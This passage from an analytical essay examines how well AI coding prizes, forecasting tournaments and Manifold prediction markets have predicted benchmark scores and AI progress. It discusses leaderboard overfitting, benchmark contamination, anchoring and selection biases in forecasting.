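The K Prize comes closer to such a comparison. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, announced it in December 2024. In *Konwinski Prize* (2024), he offered $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a new version of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix real problems reported in software projects on GitHub. The reports and fixes are public, so a model may have trained on them.

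Konwinski's K Prize closed to entries on 12 March 2025. The organisers then built the test only from problems reported after that date, so nobody could leak it before the deadline. In *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, Konwinski (2025) counted 616 teams and expected to announce the first winners three months later.

Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that the winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, solved 7.5% of the problems and received $50,000. According to All Global News' *AI Coding Challenge Results*, the best systems at the time had scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the public problems, and 34% on the full set.

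The gap may not be entirely due to models having seen the public problems. Konwinski himself wasn't sure, and there are at least two other explanations. *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results*, a TechCrunch story, quotes him as saying that the contest runs offline with limited computing and so favours smaller and open models. The 75% came from a contest without those limits. Fresh problems may also be harder or messier than ones that somebody has checked. The choice of problems can matter a lot, since the two public scores differ by 41 points even though models could have trained on both sets.

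OpenAI later found evidence for the first explanation. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, and that rising scores increasingly reflect this exposure. This doesn't show that exposure explains most of the 67-point gap. Running the winning K Prize program on SWE-bench Verified with the same hardware would help separate the causes. If it scored 10% there, the weaker models and machines would account for nearly all of the gap. If it scored 60%, the cause would have to be exposure or harder problems.

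Konwinski planned to hold a round every few months and told TechCrunch he expected people to adapt to competing on that schedule. No second-round results seem to have appeared. The first round's top score of 7.5% shows that the winning programs of March 2025 were poor at this test, but coding models have changed too much since then for that score to be evidence about current ones.

### When contestants learn the leaderboard

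Contestants can learn something about the hidden answers if they can keep asking for scores. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about them submits random answers. Each set gets about half right, some a little more and some a little less. The contestant flips every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sets. The combined answers score about 60% on the leaderboard after 100 submissions and about 79% after 1,000, but the contestant would still score 50% on new questions.

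*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals less about the hidden test data. It shows a team's new score, rounded, only if that score beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score again. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a version that requires the improvement to be statistically significant.

With a margin of five points, a contestant who starts at 50% needs 55% to see any change. Random answers to 1,000 questions reach that less than once in a thousand submissions. The contestant therefore can't tell which sets of answers to reverse, which the voting trick requires. The margin also hides small improvements from honest teams. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder keeps the leaderboard accurate even when contestants adapt to what it shows them, and found that it worked well on real entries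 from a Kaggle competition.

Contestants can get around this safeguard by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden problems needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as many problems as one account, and halving the error requires eight times as many. The 120 ARC puzzles are very few by that standard.

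ARC is somewhat protected against contestants exploiting the test through repeated entries. A random grid is always wrong, so random entries would all score zero and the contestant would learn nothing from them. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work that found that tests are generally harder to exploit by repeated use when each question has many possible answers.

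Luck among serious entries is a bigger concern. If a team submitted 100 versions of its system, each of which would solve 20% of puzzles in the long run, and their successes were independent, the best version would score about 29% on a leaderboard of 120 puzzles. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of a real system mostly solve the same puzzles. ARC Prize removes this bias by ranking teams on the private set, where the lucky version would be expected to drop back to 20%.

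*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) studied a large number of Kaggle competitions. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, it found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though teams had repeatedly tested their models on the public leaderboard. This is reassuring about ordinary contestants, most of whom are trying to build a good model and have no use for a leaderboard score that will drop in the final scoring. The finding is weaker evidence about a contest with 120 problems, since many Kaggle competitions have thousands of hidden examples, and it doesn't cover models trained on the problems.

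### Prizes that speed up what they measure

A prize pays people to improve the ability it measures, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals for 2026. It argues that this progress should be open, so it requires winners to share their methods with the whole research community. Konwinski likewise named advancing AI in the open as one of the K Prize's three purposes.

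This reply addresses the worry that a few companies will control AI. It doesn't help those who worry about the speed, and for some of them openness makes things worse, because nobody can take back a published method.

It is uncertain how much a prize speeds up progress. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that laboratories and startups shifted some of their work towards ARC, so the contest changed what people worked on. But ARC Prize 2026 offered $2 million across its three tracks, far less than the leading laboratories spend, and an unrestricted system had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 months before the contest ended. The prize probably did more for cheap, open systems, whose best score rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year.

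The incentive also affects what a score means, because people who want to win at ARC build systems for ARC, and those systems may be good at nothing else. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, as many as some language models with billions of parameters, and scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Chen and Frieder have somewhat better evidence that their approach isn't limited to one kind of puzzle, since they also came second of 4,923 teams on the video games of ARC-AGI-3, 1.4 points behind the winner.

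## Forecasting tournaments on benchmark scores

In a forecasting tournament, people predict benchmark scores such as ARC's. Nobody trades, so a shortage of traders or one rich gambler can't distort the result. Tournaments from before 2025 are out of date as evidence about the models, but they are still useful evidence about forecasters.

A forecaster usually assigns probabilities to the possible scores. The median of this forecast is the score that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% interval is a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. Once the result is known, an analyst can find its percentile in the forecast. A result at the 95th percentile means the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to anything higher.

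### Hypermind's forecasts of MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, consists of competition problems. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two test whether a model can recognise what happens in a video and whether it can recognise images altered to fool it. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part.

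Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started, and they did not expect it to reach 52% until 2025. Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast surprisingly high.

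The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the day the question resolved. Until then the best score was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' real mistake was to give so little chance to a jump of this size within the year, and the earlier deadline would have hidden it.

By June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. This time Steinhardt had registered his own forecasts, in July 2022, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts. The Metaculus crowd gave similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of news, but the MMLU result was far outside their range. Their range for MATH contained the result and was narrower than Steinhardt's. Two questions are too few to rank the platforms confidently.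 But Steinhardt had warned at the time that Hypermind's median for MMLU, 72.5%, was below the roughly 74% he expected from combining the strengths of two published models. The forecasters could have corrected at least that part of their error with public information.

Metaculus' later record on MATH looks better than it is. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by 2025. Their final median was 95%, and the result was 94.8%, almost double the 52% that Hypermind's forecasters had expected for the middle of 2025. However, the Metaculus question stayed open until the day it resolved, so the final median shows that forecasters had kept up with the news, which is much easier than predicting the score three years ahead.

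### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

The largest early tournament had 111 questions about benchmark scores, computing power, the number of papers in certain fields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to take part alongside Metaculus. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists a $50,000 prize pool and a running period of December 2020 to May 2023.

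In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear results by June 2023, using Metaculus' combined forecast when each question closed. For numerical questions like these, the log score compares the probability that the forecast put near the actual result with the probability that a flat forecast would have put there. A flat forecast, which treats every result in the permitted range as equally likely, gets a log score of zero.

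The tournament's average score was 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than a flat one. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that people forecast them less carefully. The comparison also depends on the ranges that question writers chose. Doubling a question's range halves the height of a flat forecast, so the same forecast scores better without being any more accurate. The 0.701 therefore shows that forecasters beat a flat guess by a modest margin on average, but the gap from 2.17 is weak evidence of how much worse people are at forecasting AI than other subjects.

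Prieto also checked whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If forecasts are unbiased, a tenth of the results should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. Across all 69 questions, the results roughly fit this pattern. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. They had also overestimated the economic indicators, but by little enough that it could be chance.

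Pooling can hide two opposite biases. Suppose a tournament has ten questions about benchmarks and ten about computing power. The benchmark results land at the 52nd percentile, the 57th, the 62nd and so on up to the 97th, all above the forecasters' median, while the computing power results land at the 3rd, the 8th and so on up to the 48th, all below it. Together, the twenty results are spaced almost evenly across the percentiles, as they would be for a forecaster with no bias.

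The pooled test was also fairly weak, because with 69 questions it could have missed a bias that put 65% of the results above the forecasters' medians.

Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all, so the two errors are not evidence that people judged AI about right overall. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. Forecasters who overestimated these things may have had accurate views of what models could do, or views that were too pessimistic.

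Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell when the result was further away or rose when more people took part. However, every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and 25 may already be enough that adding more makes little difference. An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew on top forecasters and AI safety experts. It averaged 1.766 on its 11 resolved numerical questions and showed no evidence of bias. Eleven questions are too few to break down by subject, so the same two errors could be present in that series but undetected.

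### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people about threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of these fields. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate. FRI rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

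By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test, and the last row is about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

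| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because the same advances in language models raise all these scores. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if any advance big enough for Olympiad gold also produced the other three results, the chances would be 2.3% and 8.6%. So FRI's four misses may amount to little more than one, though giving a 2.3% chance to something that happened is still a bad miss.

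The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, perhaps because they were more optimistic about their own technology rather than because they understood it better. Such optimism would also explain why the experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. Over all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

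Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, and none that it beat extending the trend. These results cover all 38 questions. Assuming no change would have produced a very inaccurate forecast for MATH, but FRI notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple methods do well.

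### The AI 2025 survey

People forecast benchmark scores much better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part, most of whom found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half of the participants expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was not typical of the public or even of AI researchers.

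They forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks, which cover machine-learning research, software repairs, cybersecurity contests, everyday computer use and very hard mathematics:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
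| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two starting scores changed because OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but on RE-Bench and FrontierMath the difference was tiny. The only large miss was on Cybench, where some forecasters had argued that companies would avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny. The SWE-bench Verified result was below the median forecast. Forecasters had expected companies to work hard on such a prominent benchmark and its scores to approach the ceiling quickly, as they often do.

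The participants' uncertainty was also about right. Roughly a third of them gave 80% intervals, and across the five benchmarks these intervals contained the result 81% of the time. But the rate ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and the average rests on only five outcomes, however many people forecast them.

Some of the matches are close partly because of how people measured the results. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks an untested newer model might have scored higher. The 24% for o3 on FrontierMath was OpenAI's own figure, while Epoch AI, which measured the final 40.7%, got at most 18.7% for o3. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable.

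The same people did worse on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a revenue figure from August 2024, which explains only part of the error. According to Epoch AI, revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters reasoned that it would double or triple in a year. Even tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

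### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a regular survey, known as LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In November and December 2025, FRI asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

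According to a reader's comment under that post, the test had 15 problems. The top four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the forecast of 14%, which meant about two problems. With five out of 15, the model's true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

The way the question resolves makes luck more important. Later models may score lower because the problems change over time, but FRI says that the answer will be at least 33% regardless of later scores. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. With ten such models and independent results, the chance that at least one would do so is 39%. GPT-5.2 may well be much better than its predecessors, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

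LEAP's next forecasts of this kind began to look too low even sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a software task can be, in the time it would take a human expert, before the model's success rate drops below 80%. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The experts' figure implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and only about 18 minutes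 below the experts'.

### Low pay and awkward software

After the first MATH result, Steinhardt considered whether Hypermind's forecasters had not tried very hard. The average payout was about $20 a question, too little to pay for much research. But he had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that models would score above 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

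Better pay doesn't seem to have been enough to produce good forecasts in the Metaculus tournament either, where scores were poor despite $50,000 in prizes. The groups differed in skill and interest as well as pay, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of pay. They still make laziness an unconvincing explanation for the forecasters' error on MATH.

Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, so someone who was very unsure had to look surer than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated in a comment on Steinhardt's post that without the limit there was about a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Samotsvety's forecasters used different software without this limit. The limit can make an interval too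 narrow, but it doesn't force anyone to put the median at 12.7%, so it can explain at most part of the miss on MMLU.

### Starting from the current score

People estimating an unfamiliar number often start from one in front of them and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A participant in two of these tournaments suspected that Hypermind had encouraged anchoring by showing the current scores on a graph, which would pull poorly informed forecasters' estimates downwards.

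The forecasts do follow the starting scores rather closely. These are six questions on which the score had plenty of room to rise:

| Question | Starting score | Forecast as a multiple of the start | Result as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
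| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 6.7% | 2.1 | 5.0 with GPT-5.2 |
| METR 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 2.3 | 2.1 by 8 May |

In every case the median forecaster expected the score to roughly double in about a year, whether the subject was school mathematics or computer security. This looks like anchoring, but it could also be a sensible reading of past trends, and for RE-Bench the forecast was almost exactly right. Such forecasts are far too low when a score starts near zero, because a model that has just learned to solve one kind of problem can often solve many others, which raises its score to many times the starting value.

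The announcement of o3 midway through the AI 2025 survey provides the closest thing to a test of how a starting score affects forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before o3 was lower than o3's own score, so it was already out of date by the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI, those early forecasts turned out about 30 points too low and later ones about 10 points too high, which means the announcement moved the median by about 40 points.

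This also makes the survey's good overall record less impressive. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 participants answered before o3 and 275 after it. If AI Digest had closed the survey in early December, its median for FrontierMath would probably have been another serious underestimate.

The o3 episode can't show whether forecasters were anchoring on o3's score or learning from it, because the score was both a higher starting point and real news about how fast models were improving. An organiser could distinguish the two by giving all forecasters the same news about recent models but showing the current best score on the entry form to only a random half of them.

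### Releases that forecasters couldn't see coming

Minerva, o3, GPT-5.2 and Mythos each overturned a forecast with a single result. Outsiders could not know when these models would appear or what they would score, but some people knew in advance. One Hypermind participant stayed out of the MMLU question because they had seen GPT-4's result months before the public.

When benchmark scores move in jumps, even a perfect forecaster's median will sometimes be far off. Suppose a new model has a 40% chance of raising a score from 7% to 50% this year, and the score will otherwise stay at 7%. The correct median forecast is 7%, but the result has a 40% chance of being 43 points higher and no chance of being lower. Even forecasters who understood the situation perfectly will therefore tend to have a few large misses, all in the same direction, if they are judged only by their medians.

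This excuses the forecasters only if they gave the jump a reasonable probability, and on MATH they didn't. They could have looked at other benchmarks, such as the language test LAMBADA, where a reader of Steinhardt pointed out that scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The reader added that people had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, another reason to allow for a wide range of outcomes, but admitted to saying so with hindsight. Nobody could have predicted Minerva specifically, but a forecaster who had counted how often scores on new benchmarks jump like this would have given such a jump more than the few percent that Hypermind's crowd did.

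In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would exceed 55%. They raised their forecasts a great deal after taking account of Minerva's release. By mid-2023 the best score was already 69.6%. The superforecasters evidently responded much better to a release that had happened than to the possibility of a future one.

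### What the choice of questions does

Several of these tournaments used the same benchmarks. Steinhardt's forecasters and FRI's both predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, so a reader who treats each tournament as a separate case of underestimation counts the rapid rise of those two scores twice. The results also depend on which benchmarks are chosen. Of Steinhardt's four, only one came in below the forecast, and it measures how well a model resists images deliberately altered to fool it. If a tournament had used only benchmarks like that one, readers might have concluded that people expect too much of AI.

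Question writers also tend to choose benchmarks that AI companies care about and that models still do badly on. Companies then work on those benchmarks, and the scores have far more room to rise than to fall.

The best score on record can go up but not down, so a forecast for 2026 that is too low can fail months before the deadline, while one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Suppose a panel makes ten forecasts for the end of the year, five too low and five too high. By June, results may have overtaken three of the low ones, and a progress report would then list three underestimates and no overestimates. FRI's reports on LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon are both early reports of this kind, as is *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), whose author had found by early March that one of their own forecasts for the year, about METR's 50% time horizon, was too low. These misses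 are real, but nobody can tell how typical they are until the deadline for the other forecasts has passed.

The choice of questions can't explain all of the underestimation, because Prieto also found it on benchmark questions that the organisers had fixed in advance, on four different subjects. But he also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Underestimation is therefore best established for benchmark scores, particularly on new benchmarks where models were doing badly. It was much smaller for 2025 than for 2022. There is good reason to correct for this bias by raising the median forecast for a new benchmark that stands at 7%, but much less reason to do so for a benchmark at 72%, where the AI 2025 forecasters predicted too high a score.

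## How well market prices on AI questions have matched outcomes

The tournaments tested forecasters on a handful of prominent benchmarks. Prediction markets cover a much wider range of AI questions, from launch dates to individual puzzles, and Manifold has resolved thousands of them, enough to compare prices with outcomes in bulk. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an August 2026 post by a GitHub user named Expertium, makes this comparison using data collected by Claude Opus 5. The author withdrew the post after a reader found a flaw in the method, so its figures are provisional. They are still useful because studies of the real-money exchanges don't separate AI questions from others.

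### Three prices for each market

The analysis covers every yes-or-no market that Manifold had resolved, except those that ended as N/A. It takes each market's price three days after opening, halfway between opening and resolution, and three days before resolution. To remove very poor data, the author dropped markets that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of them.

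The author then calculated each topic's Brier skill score, the improvement over always stating the base rate:

skill = 1 − Brier / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate, b, is the share of the topic's markets that resolved YES. If a forecaster gives b as the probability for every market, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is (1 − b)² for the markets that resolved YES and b² for the rest, so the average is b(1 − b).

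Of the 4,215 markets in the "ai" topic, 31.8% resolved YES, so forecasting 31.8% for every market would give a Brier score of 0.318 × 0.682, or about 0.217. Early prices had a skill score of 0.165, which means their Brier score was about 0.181. Three days before resolution, the skill score was 0.637 and the Brier score was about 0.079.

The early prices contained some information about how AI questions would resolve, but not much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would earn roughly the early score by splitting the questions into two equal groups and giving one group a 13% chance and the other 51%. To earn the late score, the forecaster could give a third of the questions an 85% chance and the rest 6%.

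| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Early skill | Midpoint skill | Late skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| technical-ai-timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| llms | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| competition-math | 359 | 44.0% | 0.089 | 0.185 | 0.412 |

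AI was an ordinary topic on Manifold, with an early score close to that of sports (0.169) and below that of US politics (0.253). The author couldn't explain why "chatgpt" came near the top of the 100 topics while "ai-safety" (0.109) came near the bottom. This may be because anyone can try ChatGPT before betting on it. The gap between "chatgpt" and "llms" would be too large to be chance if the markets were independent, but many of them probably depended on the same few releases.

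The topics are tags that users attach to markets, so topics can overlap and include company news as well as tests of ability. None of the scores in the table measures only forecasts of capability.

### Prices that started too high

Across all of Manifold, early prices were about 8 percentage points higher than the share of markets that resolved YES. The gap was about 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point near resolution. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also reported that the site leans towards YES.

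The average may exaggerate the problem for AI questions. The data include 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16.3% of which resolved YES. Their early skill score was −0.277, which is what they would have scored if traders had priced them all at about 36%. The author thinks these markets probably account for a good part of the 8 points, but gives no separate figure for AI questions.

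The resolutions also show why the skill score is useful. Their early Brier score works out at about 0.174, slightly better than the 0.181 for AI, even though traders would have done much better by stating the base rate. Brier scores are low for rare events even when the forecasts are poor.

Even if AI prices started 8 points too high, subtracting 8 points from every price would lower the Brier score by only about 0.08², or 0.006. Most of the early error came from traders failing to tell which events would happen.

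### What the filters knew about the future

A commenter pointed out that the analysis chose its markets using facts nobody knew when the prices were set. On day three, a trader doesn't know how many people will eventually bet or, in many cases, when the market will resolve. Selecting markets this way can make well-calibrated prices look biased.

Suppose there are 100 markets on whether a company will release a model within a month. On day three, traders give each release a 40% chance, and 40 of the releases happen, so the prices are perfectly calibrated. Ten of the releases come before day seven. Those markets resolve YES immediately, and the filter drops them for lasting less than a week. Of the 90 markets left, 30 resolve YES, or 33%, so the prices appear to be 7 percentage points too high. The real filter may have had a smaller effect, but it could explain part of the apparent lean towards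 YES.

Using only resolved markets can cause the opposite error. If there are 100 markets on whether a model will pass some test by 2030, and 20 have resolved by August 2026 because a model passed, all 20 in the data are YES, so any price below 100% on them will look too low. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in tests of AI forecasters. One of its examples is a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who knows that the question had resolved by 2025 can work out that the answer is no. In one published set of test questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way.

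Expertium accepted the criticism and planned to filter by each market's scheduled closing date instead. But Manifold overwrites that date when a market resolves early, so the original date was no longer available. Expertium then found it surprisingly hard to remove the bias while keeping the same markets in all three snapshots, and returned the post to draft. No corrected version seems to have appeared.

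The two errors push in opposite directions, so nobody can correct the published scores by a fixed amount. The large improvement between the early and late snapshots is probably real, since it appears in every topic, but small differences between topics deserve little weight.

### A year before the answer

Markets a year from resolution had an early skill score of about zero, meaning that their prices a few days after opening predicted outcomes about as well as the base rate did. This is the most relevant result for someone who wants to know what models will do next year. Markets with little trading and many months to go did even worse.

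A score of zero is better than it sounds, because the formula takes its base rate from the outcomes themselves. It therefore compares the market prices with a forecaster who knew in advance exactly what share of the markets would resolve YES. Someone looking at a new AI market has to guess that share, which ranged from 24% for "ai-safety" to 44% for "competition-math".

Near resolution, the pattern reversed, and the markets that had been open longest had the best skill scores. The author couldn't explain why. This may be partly because the snapshots are a fixed number of days from the start and end. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening while a market is open, and the risk is the same every day. If it hasn't happened with three days left, the chance that it still will is about 19% in a ten-day market but only 0.6% in a one-year market. Traders in the one-year market can score very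 well by noticing that little time is left.

This also means the late score isn't much use to someone reading the price of an open market. If a model passes a test in March, nine months before the deadline, the late snapshot comes from three days before the pass. Nobody looking at the price that day could have known the market was about to resolve.

Real-money prices are also less reliable further from resolution. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate how far prices should be adjusted to match outcomes. The adjustment multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a slope, where 1 means no change. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before the market closed and 1.32 for trades more than a month before. If prices don't lean towards YES or NO overall, a slope of 1.32 turns a price of 70 cents into a probability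 of about 75%, and 20 cents into about 14%.

Kalshi prices long before a question resolved were too close to 50%, as one would expect if traders are reluctant to lock up their money. That reluctance can't fully explain Manifold's early prices, because it would make high prices too low, and even Manifold's high prices were too high.

### More trading, up to a point

On Manifold, prices became more accurate as a market's total trading volume rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain coming by 1,000. At the lowest volumes, prices were barely more accurate than the base rate. For useful information, the author suggests looking for markets with at least 350 mana of trading and at least 20 days between opening and resolution. The trading threshold is low, since 350 mana is about a third of what Manifold gives each new user for free.

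In markets above 10,000 mana, early and midpoint prices were less accurate than in smaller markets, and late prices were no more accurate. One explanation, from Opus 5, is that the biggest markets concern elections and sports tournaments, which are hard to predict, but the topic scores contradict this for elections. A commenter proposed that entertaining markets attract more bets and are also less predictable.

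Another possible explanation is that volume was measured at the end. People rush to trade when something surprising happens, so a high final volume may be a sign that the early price was badly wrong. This would explain why heavily traded markets had worse early prices but not worse late ones. An analyst could test this by counting only the trades made before each snapshot, as Expertium intended to do.

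Evidence from politics suggests that the number of traders and the amount they bet both affect how accurate prediction markets are. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi and Polymarket were more accurate than every poll-based model in the national presidential race. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had low volume, were less accurate. *Political Leanings in Web3 Betting* (2024) linked more participants in Polymarket's political markets to better predictions but found that higher volume might add noise.

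Markets on narrow AI questions will usually be thinly traded, more like those on a House district than those on a presidential race. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* reports that Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 questions averaged only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, and they did. Questions about benchmark scores face a similar risk from unexpected model releases such as Minerva.

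### Manifold's GPT-4 markets

A Manifold employee reviewed the site's best-known AI markets in *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, written just after the model's release in March 2023. The post covers both successes and failures, but the employee chose which markets to discuss, so it can't show how accurate the site was in general. It is useful mainly for its account of what moved each price.

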